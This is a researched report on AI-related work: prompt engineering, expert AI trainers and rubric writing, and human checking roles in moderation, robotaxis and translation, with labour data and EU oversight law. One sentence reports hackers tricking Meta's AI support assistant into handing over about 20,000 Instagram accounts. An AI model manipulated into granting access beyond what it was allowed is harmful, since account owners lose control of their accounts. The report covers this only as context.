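The reply is right about usefulness but less convincing about pay. In CFO Brew's *So long, prompt engineers* (2023), the finance executive Glenn Hopper predicted that being good at prompts would soon be like being good at Google searches. Searching well helps in almost any office job, but employers rarely pay extra for it because so many people can do it. Adverts that mention prompting show that employers want the skill, but not that they pay more for it. Autor argues that expertise must be scarce to earn a premium, which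 suggests that prompting eventually won't raise salaries.

The terms used in job adverts also change fast. The course provider edX listed ChatGPT and prompt engineering among the three AI skills whose mentions were growing fastest. Later, Lightcast's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* found that fewer postings mentioned ChatGPT than a year earlier, while more than 86,000 mentioned agentic AI. The ability to test a model's answers carries over to new tools more easily than memorised phrases that worked on one version of one chatbot.

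Absorption was fairly gentle for people who already had jobs. The companies that build language models still employed prompt engineers in 2025, and Korn Ferry reported that many other firms were moving theirs into different AI roles. People outside these firms gained much less. If 500 employees of an insurer each spend two hours a week writing prompts and checking the results, that is 1,000 hours of new work a week, equal to 25 full-time jobs, but the insurer need not hire anyone to do it. The new tasks are a form of reinstatement, but a clerk who lost a job elsewhere can do them only by first being hired as a claims handler, an accountant or an engineer.

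People who trained for the title also risked bad timing. The US Labor Department approved its prompt engineer apprenticeship in August 2024, 16 months after searches for the job on Indeed peaked. An apprentice who started that month and worked full-time would have completed the required 2,000 hours around August 2025, four months after Vu and Oppenlaender counted 72 vacancies in 60 countries. The apprenticeship also taught Python, which would still have been useful.

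## AI trainers with professional expertise, 2022 to 2026

Employers advertised few jobs for prompt engineers, but AI companies have paid tens of thousands of people to teach their models. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) calls professional AI trainers the one clear example of new work that AI has created. Lawyers, doctors, cooks and screenwriters now write and grade material for chatbots, usually as contractors. Accenture predicted something like this in 2017. The best-paid trainers earn many times what crowd workers earned for labelling images, but their work can stop just as suddenly.

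### From ranking answers to writing rubrics

A language model trained only to predict the next word can write fluently without answering the question. In early 2022 OpenAI described how it had trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to thousands of requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions to score the first model's answers during further training. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

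Ranking works when the rater can see which answer is better. Most people can compare two holiday itineraries, but a rater who doesn't know a tax rule may prefer whichever explanation of it sounds more confident. AI developers therefore began to look for accountants, doctors and lawyers.

By 2025 they were also asking these professionals for rubrics, which are lists of scoring rules for a particular request. For a request to review a shop's lease for the tenant, a property lawyer might award ten points for noticing that the rent can only go up, award five for giving the deadline for ending the lease, and deduct ten for citing a law that does not exist. A model can then check any answer against each rule and add up the points, and the developer can use the score in training. The lawyer may also write an ideal answer or explain the reasoning behind it. A single task can take several hours.

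Some customers pay only for rubrics on requests that their model gets wrong, so the work becomes harder as the model improves.

### Why tasks with checkable answers need fewer people

A computer can check whether a program runs and passes its tests, so a model can attempt the same programming task thousands of times and learn from the results without anyone rating each attempt. The same is true of an arithmetic problem with a known answer. People still have to write the tasks and the tests, but one test works for any number of attempts, whereas a person's ranking of two answers covers only those two.

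No such test exists for whether a marketing plan is persuasive or legal advice is prudent. Rubrics are an attempt to create one, and the better they work, the less often a developer has to consult the expert again.

Developers also train AI agents in simulated workplaces, where software can often detect whether the agent has finished the job. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of expert trainers, bought Deeptune in 2026. Deeptune's staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by Mercor's chief executive (Foody, 2026). Some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in some cases, so Mercor has invested in a possible substitute for its own contractors.

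### The suppliers and their customers

AI developers usually buy expert data from suppliers, which recruit the professionals, assign the tasks and check the results. Scale AI, Surge AI, Turing and Mercor are among the best known. Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI in June 2025, which gave Meta's competitors a reason to take their work elsewhere.

Mercor's finances are the best documented. The company began in 2023 as a recruitment service for software engineers, and switched to supplying experts when AI developers kept asking for them. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts its gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. Sacra's analyst profile, *Mercor*, estimates that by the end of October revenue was running at $3 billion a year, up from $760 million at the end of 2025.

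About 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build large AI models, and its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It therefore depends on a few buyers, as Appen did before Google left. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on the same financial documents.

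### How many people do the work

Foody writes that Mercor's network has more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, or roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026. That averages $82 each for five million people, so most of them cannot have done much paid work in that period. Sacra reports that Mercor has hired more than 100,000 contractors to date and that more than 30,000 are active each week.

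Even the weekly figure overstates the number of jobs. Sacra cites average pay of more than $85 an hour, and at that rate $410 million pays for about 185,000 hours a week, equal to about 4,600 full-time jobs. Spread over 30,000 people, that is about six hours a week each. By the same method, October's revenue would pay for about 11,000 full-time jobs. The numbers may be higher, because the average dates from earlier in Mercor's growth and some of its largest projects pay far less than $85.

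Mercor is only one supplier, and the others publish little of the data needed for the same calculation. Expert training probably provides tens of thousands of full-time jobs at most. That is enough to count as a real occupation compared with the other predicted AI jobs, but it is small next to the white-collar professions it recruits from.

### Pay and contract terms

Pay depends heavily on the field. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reported rates of $100 an hour or more for specialised professionals. Writers heard of rates of $150 an hour in early 2026. At the lower end, Mercor paid people $21 an hour in 2025 to describe Instagram videos for Meta.

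Someone who earned $85 an hour and worked six hours a week all year would make about $27,000. That would be a useful supplement for a lawyer with a practice, but someone who had lost a full-time job could not live on it in most American cities.

The suppliers generally hire trainers as independent contractors, who have no right to overtime, sick pay or unemployment insurance. Mercor's contractors install software that records their working time, and confidentiality agreements bar them from describing projects in detail. Workers filed three class-action lawsuits against Mercor in late 2025 and early 2026, arguing that it controls their work so closely that it should treat them as employees. Mercor says that the work is project-based and can pause or end at any time, and that some people had expected a full-time job.

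### A survey of American data workers

The fullest account of conditions in the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of Google staff and contractors, and TechEquity, a group that campaigns on technology and workers' rights. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The union tested the questionnaire on its members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. Participation was voluntary, and the two groups told people in the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* that the results would support worker organisations. People with grievances were probably more likely to reply, so the percentages may overstate how bad conditions are across the industry.

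The respondents were also a different group from the lawyers paid $400 an hour. They worked for 28 suppliers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize, and many rated search results or chatbot answers. Mercor was one of the suppliers, but not among the largest employers.

Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Independent contractors reported a median of $20.50 an hour, almost as much as full-time employees. Part-time employees, the largest group, reported $14.60. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and more than half had at least one other job.

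Unpaid waiting reduced these earnings further. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent were paid for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight hours a week without pay earns about $11.75 per hour at the computer. More than half also took unpaid tests to qualify for projects, sometimes without getting any work afterwards. Employers had suspended 31 per cent of respondents at some point, nearly always without pay.

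Few workers saw a chance to advance. The median respondent had been with the same employer for a year, and workers described promotions that brought more duties but little extra money. One worker with a doctorate was recruited as a biology expert but ended up doing the same tasks as people without degrees. Confidentiality agreements made it hard to describe the job on a résumé. Google also relaxed its demand for expertise. Until late 2024 it encouraged raters to skip specialist answers they could not judge, but after that it encouraged them to rate the parts they understood.

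The job suited some people well. Many valued the remote work and flexible hours, and 34 per cent of respondents had a disability. In 2023 the union helped Google raters win a rise from as little as $10 an hour to $14.

### Projects that end within days

Expert work comes in bursts because developers order data in batches. A developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and pays a supplier to find chemists. The chemists work until the batch is complete, then wait while the developer trains the model and measures the effect. The developer may then order more, ask for something slightly different, choose another supplier or decide that it has enough. The supplier often gets little warning itself, and keeps more people on call than it needs so that the next batch will go quickly.

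One former content marketer told a reporter in 2026 that she had lost her work to AI and joined a Mercor project to write rubrics. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for a deposit on a flat.

In *I Work in Hollywood*, an unemployed screenwriter named Fowler describes hearing about Mercor in a Facebook group for television writers, where someone called the job easy money. Between February and April 2026, Fowler was hired for and fired from seven projects on four platforms, according to an extract in Longreads. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

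Large projects end the same way. The Instagram project, which Mercor called Musen, had about 5,000 workers at its peak. Futurism cites a contractor who said managers had kept stressing that the client was happy and had extended the project to the end of the year. Mercor closed it in November 2025, then invited the workers to join a new project with the same tasks for $16 an hour, 24 per cent less than before. According to AI Productivity, Mercor presented the change as offering steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours. Thousands accepted, which suggests that they had few better options.

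These are individual accounts, and people who had good experiences are less likely to talk to journalists. But the accounts agree with each other and with Mercor's own description of the work, and the survey found similar problems at other suppliers.

### Dismissed for using AI

Developers pay for human judgement, so suppliers forbid contractors to use AI. Models trained on too much machine-written text can get worse, which is known as model collapse. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that a project could have more than 10,000 people. Two of the contractors said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI, and another person showed what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, confirmed that it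 removes anyone it catches using AI.

Catching trainers who use AI to do their work is difficult. The documents told reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to look at the overall pattern of someone's work instead. Reviewers watched for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, and tasks finished suspiciously fast.

Time pressure is one reason that contractors cheat. One retail expert on a Mercor project had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. She began using one chatbot to write questions that chatbots would get wrong, and another to make them sound human. Low morale is another reason. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

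If this is common, developers are paying for expertise they do not always get, and they have another reason to replace human raters with a model, which at least applies the same standard each time.

### Cuts at xAI and Google

Elon Musk's company xAI employed its annotators directly and called them AI tutors. On 12 September 2025 it laid off at least 500 of them by email, about a third of its 1,500-person annotation team, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. The cuts fell on generalists, who labelled and sorted many kinds of material, and xAI planned to hire more specialists in science, finance, medicine and coding. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reports that the company promised to pay the dismissed tutors until their contracts ended or until 30 November. That was far more than a contractor on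 a cancelled Mercor project would get.

The following Monday, the head of the team told the remaining staff that they could "breathe a sigh of relief". xAI then dismissed more people, according to Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month*. The company also promised annotators a 10 per cent pay rise.

The move to specialists may not have lasted long. xAI had said it would expand its specialist team tenfold, but Miller (2026) reported in June, in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, that the company had paused that hiring. The report comes from a minor financial site and lacks strong confirmation. If it is right, demand for specialist tutors at xAI grew for less than nine months.

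Google's cuts affected people who were already specialists. In 2023 GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi, began building a team of "super raters" to assess and improve Google's AI answers. Tom's Hardware reports that the raters needed a master's degree or a doctorate. In August 2025 more than 200 of the contract workers on Google's AI projects lost their jobs without warning, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025).

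Google was reportedly developing a model to rate AI answers, and some raters feared that they were training their replacement. Many believed the cuts were a punishment for complaining about pay and trying to form a union, and two filed complaints with the federal labour board. Google replied that GlobalLogic was responsible for the raters. Neither explanation for the cuts has been proved, and both could be partly true. Whatever the cause, these raters lost their jobs despite having postgraduate degrees.

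### Models that rate other models

In AI feedback, a model does the rating that people did for InstructGPT. The developer gives it a request, two answers and some written principles, such as "choose the answer that is less likely to help someone commit a crime". The model picks one, and the developer trains on thousands of these choices as if people had made them. In December 2022 Anthropic described a version called Constitutional AI, in which models rated harmfulness and people still rated helpfulness. In 2023 researchers at Google compared the two kinds of feedback for writing summaries. Readers liked the results about equally, and the researchers estimated that the AI ratings cost less than a tenth as much.

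Rubrics combine the two methods. In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of medical answers, for which 262 doctors helped write more than 48,000 scoring criteria covering 5,000 conversations. A model graded answers against these criteria, so OpenAI could test new models without having doctors grade each answer, though it did need doctors to confirm that the model's grading agreed with theirs.

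Developers don't publish how many ratings they buy, so it is hard to tell how much human rating these methods have displaced. The cuts at Google are weak evidence at best, and Tom's Hardware was not sure that Google's rating model was ready when they happened. One survey respondent who worked on Google projects had been asked to rate AI answers to tasks that were themselves about rating AI. This shows that Google was trying to build AI that could rate AI, but not how well it worked.

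Mercor's revenue, however, rose steeply after AI feedback had become routine, so models have not yet reduced the overall demand for human experts. Models have probably reduced the hours needed for each skill. Sacra reports that a model trained on nearly 2,000 of Mercor's cases ranked first on the corporate-law part of a test that Mercor also designed. If each case took a lawyer eight hours, the whole set would take one person about eight years of full-time work, which is too little for a law school to plan its intake around. The model passed only 26.6 per cent of the test's tasks at the first attempt, so experts still had plenty to teach it.

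### Lasting demand or a series of short contracts

Foody expects demand to last. The United States has more than 800 occupations, each with tasks on which nobody has yet tested a model, and every company has its own systems and standards that a model must learn. As models become more capable, more companies will want to use them for specialised work and will need experts to set the standard. Mercor has told investors that by 2028 it will earn more from start-ups and large companies than from model makers. It also plans to open an office in Asia to win customers there, including Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

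Foody was announcing a $750 million investment that valued Mercor at $20 billion, so he had good reason to be optimistic. Still, revenue has grown about as fast as his argument implies. The growth also fits Gray and Suri's argument that automation keeps creating new small tasks for people.

The financial forecasts in the same documents are less encouraging for the experts. Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 per cent in 2030. Experts would then receive at most $44 of every $100 that customers spend, compared with up to $67 now. Their total pay could still rise, but only if revenue grew by more than half. Hourly pay need not fall, because Mercor also sells ready-made data, which it can sell to several customers after paying for the experts' hours once.

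Individual trainers can also lose their work while the total grows. A man with a master's degree in linguistics had written rubrics steadily for a year when, in late 2025, he found it much harder to think of questions the models could not answer. They could now handle even obscure theories and little-known Indigenous languages. His output fell from three or four accepted rubrics a week to one at best, and the project ended. When he described this in 2026, he had been out of work for five months. The platforms were still recruiting, but for doctors, human-resources managers and teachers.

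Both readings are therefore right. Demand for expert trainers as a whole has grown for four years and may well continue to grow, but demand for any one person's expertise can run out in months. The generalists whom xAI dismissed could not become doctors in time to apply for its specialist posts, so the common description of the change as a move up a ladder of skills is misleading, because it suggests that the same people can climb from one rung to the next.

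Evidence that experts stay in work for several years, for example because companies keep them on to update the standards their AI systems must meet, would change this picture. Foody's plan to sell to ordinary businesses could create such posts, since a bank's rules change every year and a model trained on the old ones would need correcting. There is little sign of such posts yet. Survey respondents who were still in the job had a median tenure of one year.

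For some displaced workers, AI training has been easier to enter than any other new AI job, because customers want the knowledge these workers already have. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a 61-year-old motoring journalist laid off in 2024, now critiques AI-written news articles for Mercor. Banks and law firms are unlikely to share their working methods with AI developers, so Sacra sees their former employees as a valuable source of that knowledge. The work relies on skills from people's earlier jobs and rarely teaches them new ones. A laid-off journalist can reasonably take it to cover the rent, but should keep looking for other work from the first day.

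## How fast the human checking of AI systems is automated

AI trainers do most of their work before the public uses a model. Forecasts also include jobs checking AI systems already in use. People in these jobs, often called human-in-the-loop roles, correct or approve what an automated system does, and newer titles such as "agent manager" describe similar work. Social media platforms, robotaxi companies and translation agencies have paid people to do this work for years, so there is some evidence of how long such jobs last.

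### How many reviewers a system needs

The number of reviewers depends on four quantities:

reviewers needed = items × share reviewed × minutes per item ÷ minutes worked per reviewer

As a hypothetical illustration, suppose a company's software handles 1 million posts a day and people review 20 per cent of them. If each review takes 1.5 minutes and a reviewer works 450 minutes a day, the company needs 667 reviewers. Some years later the software handles 10 million posts a day, but people review only 1 per cent of them. The company now needs 333 reviewers, half as many, although it handles ten times as many posts.

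The company would still need all 667 reviewers if it sent them 2 per cent of the posts instead of 1 per cent, or if each review took three minutes. Three-minute reviews are quite possible, because software tends to settle the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people. A forecast that supervision jobs will multiply as AI spreads is based only on the number of items. The share reviewed can fall much faster than that number grows, because a company can lower it by letting the software act alone when it is slightly less certain.

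### Content moderators

Software removes posts, videos and advertisements that clearly break a platform's rules, and human moderators handle doubtful cases and appeals. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish the size of their moderation staff twice a year, which makes moderators easier to count than most people who check AI.

TikTok's figures show the trend best. The first two counts in the table come from Kroet's *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (2024), the third from Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, and the last two from Social Media Today.

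| Period | TikTok moderators covering the EU |
|---|---|
| October to December 2023 | 6,287 |
| First half of 2024 | 6,354 |
| December 2024 | 5,807 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 |

The number fell by 41 per cent in two years, mostly during 2025. It then rose by 64, but that count predates the latest cuts. In July 2026 TikTok announced that it would dismiss hundreds of moderators as it moved to AI, according to TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor*. Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* reported in November 2026 that dismissed workers were fighting the cuts.

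Software did not take over all of the lost work. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of people, while the platforms invested in AI and moved some of the work elsewhere. A dismissed moderator in Dublin may therefore have lost the job to a lower-paid worker rather than to software. TikTok's count covers moderators who handle EU content, so it may miss such moves if the new staff handle the same content from another country.

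The best-known measure of automation in moderation is the share of removals that software makes without human review. For TikTok this was 93.8 per cent in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and 94.1 per cent in the first half of 2026. This share is a poor guide to how much work is left for people. In the first half of 2026 TikTok removed about 104 million items, so people helped remove roughly 6 million. That is about 13 per working day for each of 3,738 moderators, who must spend most of their time on other work, such as appeals and posts they decide to leave up.

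Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the eight largest social media platforms' first reports in the EU's common format and found problems with consistency and completeness in all of them. X's moderator counts were inconsistent, Meta's included staff shared across its apps, and YouTube did not explain its count of 6,024. Earlier research had found that X, Facebook and Instagram showed heavy use of full automation in their reports but not in their entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. TikTok's series is useful mainly because it is long and the fall is too large to be a quirk of counting.

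Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites a Financial Times report that AI handled 50 per cent of review tasks at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in June 2026, and that the company wanted to reach 90 per cent by the end of the year. The target is a share of tasks, although the headline refers to staff. If the total number of tasks stayed the same, the number done by people would fall by four-fifths, from 50 to 10 per cent of the total. Staff numbers might fall less if the remaining tasks took longer.

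By November, employees were telling the Guardian that "skeleton teams" ran Meta's moderation, some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They also complained that the AI missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts it should have left up. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's reply that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations. Meta ran the tests itself, but both accounts could be true, because results can improve on average while getting worse in smaller languages. Human moderation had gaps in smaller languages too. In 2024, for example, TikTok had no moderators for Maltese or Irish.

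Many people would not want these jobs to last in their old form. Moderators look at violent and abusive material all day, and Meta's longtime contractor in Kenya, Sama, drew accusations of running a sweatshop. A government might want to protect moderators' incomes without keeping them in moderation.

### From safety drivers to remote assistants

In Pony AI's *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), Tiancheng Lou, the Chinese company's technology chief, described three stages of robotaxi development. At first, a safety operator sits in every car and takes over when something goes wrong. Then a few dozen cars run with nobody from the company on board. Finally, hundreds run without operators, at all hours and in all weather. Lou said Pony had reached the final stage in 2024.

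Once the operator leaves the car, remote staff help when the software cannot determine what to do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described this work to US senator Edward Markey, who had written to seven companies about it. A truck that meets an unusual road closure sends a request to a remote specialist, who suggests what to do. The truck follows the suggestion only if its software finds a safe way to do so, and the specialist cannot steer or brake. Tesla's remote operators can drive a car as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour.

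Early remote operations needed many people. In 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2023). Only some of them were remote assistants. According to Gizmodo, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, largely confirmed this account, including that cars received help every four to five miles. Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and each car was in contact with one 2 to 4 per cent of the time, so in theory one person could have served 25 to 50 cars. Cruise probably needed more staff because requests bunch together, for instance when police close a busy street, and a stopped car cannot wait long.

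In February 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo reported in *Advice, Not Control* that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one assistant for about 43 cars, although some of the cars are always parked or charging. Covering 70 posts around the clock takes about 294 people working 40 hours a week, plus cover for holidays and sickness.

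Waymo's remote jobs replace only a small part of the driving work its cars take over. If a human driver completes two rides an hour, 400,000 rides a week would require about 5,000 full-time drivers, or 17 for each remote assistant. Half of the assistants work in the Philippines, so perhaps 150 of these jobs are in the United States. Waymo also told Markey that it was creating thousands of American jobs for mechanics, professional drivers and operations experts, but gave no exact number.

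Waymo's letter to Senator Edward J. Markey withholds its exact ratio of staff to cars as a trade secret but explains why the ratio keeps improving. Better software has reduced requests for help per mile, and the software answers most of its own requests before a person replies. Waymo expects both trends to continue and plans to adjust its staffing. Outsiders cannot check how fast requests are falling because all seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office.

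The number of remote assistants can still grow because the fleets are growing quickly. Pony AI expected one assistant to cover 30 cars by the end of 2025. *PONY AI Inc. Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026) reports a fleet of 1,975 cars and a plan for more than 3,500 by the end of the year. At that ratio, Pony would need 66 assistants on duty for 1,975 cars and 117 for 3,500.

These jobs are relatively easy for displaced drivers to enter. Tesla looks for people with ride-hailing experience, and Aurora has retrained some of its own commercially licensed drivers as remote specialists. Aurora asks its specialists to have a basic driving licence and a clean record and to complete its course. They are employees with benefits and shares, and they work 12-hour shifts, including nights. Waymo uses outside vendors in the Philippines, where applicants need a local driving licence and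 good English.

### Translators who correct machine output

Translation agencies often give translators a machine's draft to correct, a task the industry calls post-editing. Translators were already doing this before much better neural systems arrived in 2016. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) cites a 2014 survey in which 38.63 per cent of respondents used machine translation in their work, and a 2023 survey of the European industry that put its use at more than 30 per cent of professional translation. The surveys measured different things, so the figures do not show that the use of machine translation has fallen.

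Post-editing, the correction of machine translations, now has its own price. CBTI-BKVT (2025), the Belgian translators' association, asked freelancers separately about their rates for translating, revising another person's translation and post-editing. GTS Translation, a translation company, surveyed freelancers about post-editing in 2025. *The state of machine translation post editing*, an article in the trade magazine tcworld, puts the number of respondents in the hundreds. About half charged their normal rate, arguing that correcting a machine translation can take as long as translating. Most of the others gave discounts of 10 to 30 per cent, and some gave as much as 50 per cent. GTS also reports a general fall in prices per word.

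A translator who gives a 10 per cent discount has to process 11 per cent more words an hour to earn the same. A 30 per cent discount requires 43 per cent more, and a 50 per cent discount requires twice as many. Where post-editing is faster, an individual translator can earn more, but the profession as a whole may not. If each translator finishes 40 per cent more words a day, customers have to order 40 per cent more text to keep everyone in work.

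No official count separates post-editors from other translators, so nobody knows whether customers have ordered that much more. The surveys also reach only working translators, so they miss anyone who quit because of falling rates and probably understate the damage.

### Volume, costly errors and liability

Growth in the number of items to check slows the loss of checking jobs, but it has not stopped it in moderation. TikTok's monthly users in the EU rose from 135.9 million in October 2023 to 189 million in the first half of 2026. If its moderation staff had grown at the same rate, it would have had about 8,700 moderators in 2026 instead of 3,738.

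Mistakes also create work, though often less than people expect. TikTok's software removed about 105 million items in the second half of 2025 without prior human review, and later checks confirmed 97.6 per cent of those decisions. If the other 2.4 per cent were wrong, the software made about 2.5 million mistakes in six months. Under the formula, correcting them all at 1.5 minutes each would take only about 67 full-time reviewers. Finding the mistakes would take far more people, but platforms can leave much of that to users who appeal.

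Rare errors matter more when they are expensive or dangerous. Hackers recently tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts, but Meta still went ahead with its plan to automate content review. Robotaxi companies have been more careful, presumably because a mistake can kill someone, and kept a person in every car until they trusted the software.

Liability gives companies another reason to keep people involved. GTS Translation found that translators of legal and medical texts felt less pressure on their prices, perhaps because a mistranslated contract or dosage can lead to a lawsuit. Waymo leaves collisions and contact with the police to a senior team based entirely in the United States. But liability costs can fall as a system builds up a safety record, and an insurer that trusts the software has little reason to require human involvement.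 Pony AI's insurance already cost half as much as an ordinary taxi's in early 2025, and the company then negotiated a further 18 per cent cut.

### Laws that require human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with suitable training and authority. The high-risk category includes AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school.

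These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the delayed duties. An employer that had planned to hire overseers for August 2026 could wait another 16 months.

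Even when Article 14 applies, it may create few jobs. It sets no minimum share of decisions for people to review and no ratio of staff to decisions. Its one numerical rule is that, in most cases, two people must separately confirm a match by a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. A bank might satisfy the general duty with a few trained people overseeing thousands of loan decisions a day. Content moderation and translation are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Moderators have some protection under the Digital Services Act, which forbids platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone.

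A fixed ratio of operators to cars protects more jobs. According to Human Progress, a project of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, China long required about one remote operator for every three driverless cars, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs. Under that rule Pony's 1,975 cars would need 658 operators on duty, ten times as many as at one for every 30. China has since loosened the rule. Any government that wants its robotaxi companies to grow has a reason to do the same, so such a ratio is a weak basis for a career.

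### Why checkers stop checking

People hired to catch a machine's mistakes often get worse at it as the machine improves, partly because people are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

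The reviewer in the earlier illustration checks 300 items a day. If the machine is wrong once in 100 items, the reviewer sees three mistakes a day and stays fairly alert. If it is wrong once in 10,000, the reviewer sees one mistake about every 33 working days. At that rate, approving everything without looking would be correct 99.99 per cent of the time, and the manager could hardly tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. Researchers call the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes automation bias, and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it.

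Checking jobs can lose their skill before they are eliminated. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to monitor a process, which they do badly, and to take over in emergencies, for which they no longer get enough practice. Post-editors paid by the word also have a financial reason to check less carefully, because they earn more by leaving an acceptable sentence alone than by making it good. An employer who sees reviewers change almost nothing may reasonably conclude that fewer items need review, even if the reviewers were missing errors.

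Employers can keep reviewers alert by mixing in items with known mistakes, as labelling companies do. Waymo avoids part of the problem by having its assistants answer specific questions as they come up instead of watching cars. It also tests them on sampled cases and makes them recertify every six months, although it measures their speed as well as their accuracy.

Machines can also rely too much on people. American crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. Waymo had told Markey that its cars can reject bad suggestions. The case supports training remote staff better, but it could equally lead Waymo to rely on them less.

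### What the fast cases have in common

| Service | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok moderation, EU | 6,354 moderators, first half of 2024 | 3,738 moderators, first half of 2026 |
| Meta content review | AI did 50 per cent of tasks, June 2026 | Target of 90 per cent by end of 2026 |
| Robotaxis | 15 to 20 cars per remote assistant, Cruise, 2023 | About 43 cars per remote assistant, Waymo, February 2026 |
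| Translation | 39 per cent of those surveyed used machine translation, 2014 | About half of freelancers surveyed still charged full rates for post-editing, 2025 |

The robotaxi figures come from two companies that may define remote assistants differently, so they show the direction of change better than its speed. Even so, the number of people needed per post or car has fallen sharply within two or three years, whereas translators still correct machine drafts more than a decade after the practice became common.

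Control over the work probably explains much of the difference. TikTok, Meta and Waymo each own the software, decide when it may act alone, and employ the checkers directly or through contractors, so one management decision can end thousands of human reviews. In translation, thousands of agencies, customers and freelancers negotiate separately, and a customer unhappy with a machine's draft can still pay a person to rewrite it.

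In the fast cases, companies also use the checks to improve the software. Aurora reviews recorded sessions with its remote specialists to improve its product, so the specialists help reduce the need for their own advice, much as human raters helped make AI feedback possible. But translation agencies can also train their systems on translators' corrections, so this reuse alone cannot explain why translation has changed more slowly.

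The severity of mistakes affects how checking jobs decline more than how far they eventually decline. Platforms can automate moderation gradually because they can restore wrongly deleted posts. Because a crash can't be undone, a robotaxi company keeps one person per car for years, then moves almost at once to one person for dozens of cars when it trusts the software. Staffing numbers therefore give safety drivers less warning than they give moderators, and a permit to run cars with nobody on board is a better warning for drivers than a fall in headcount.

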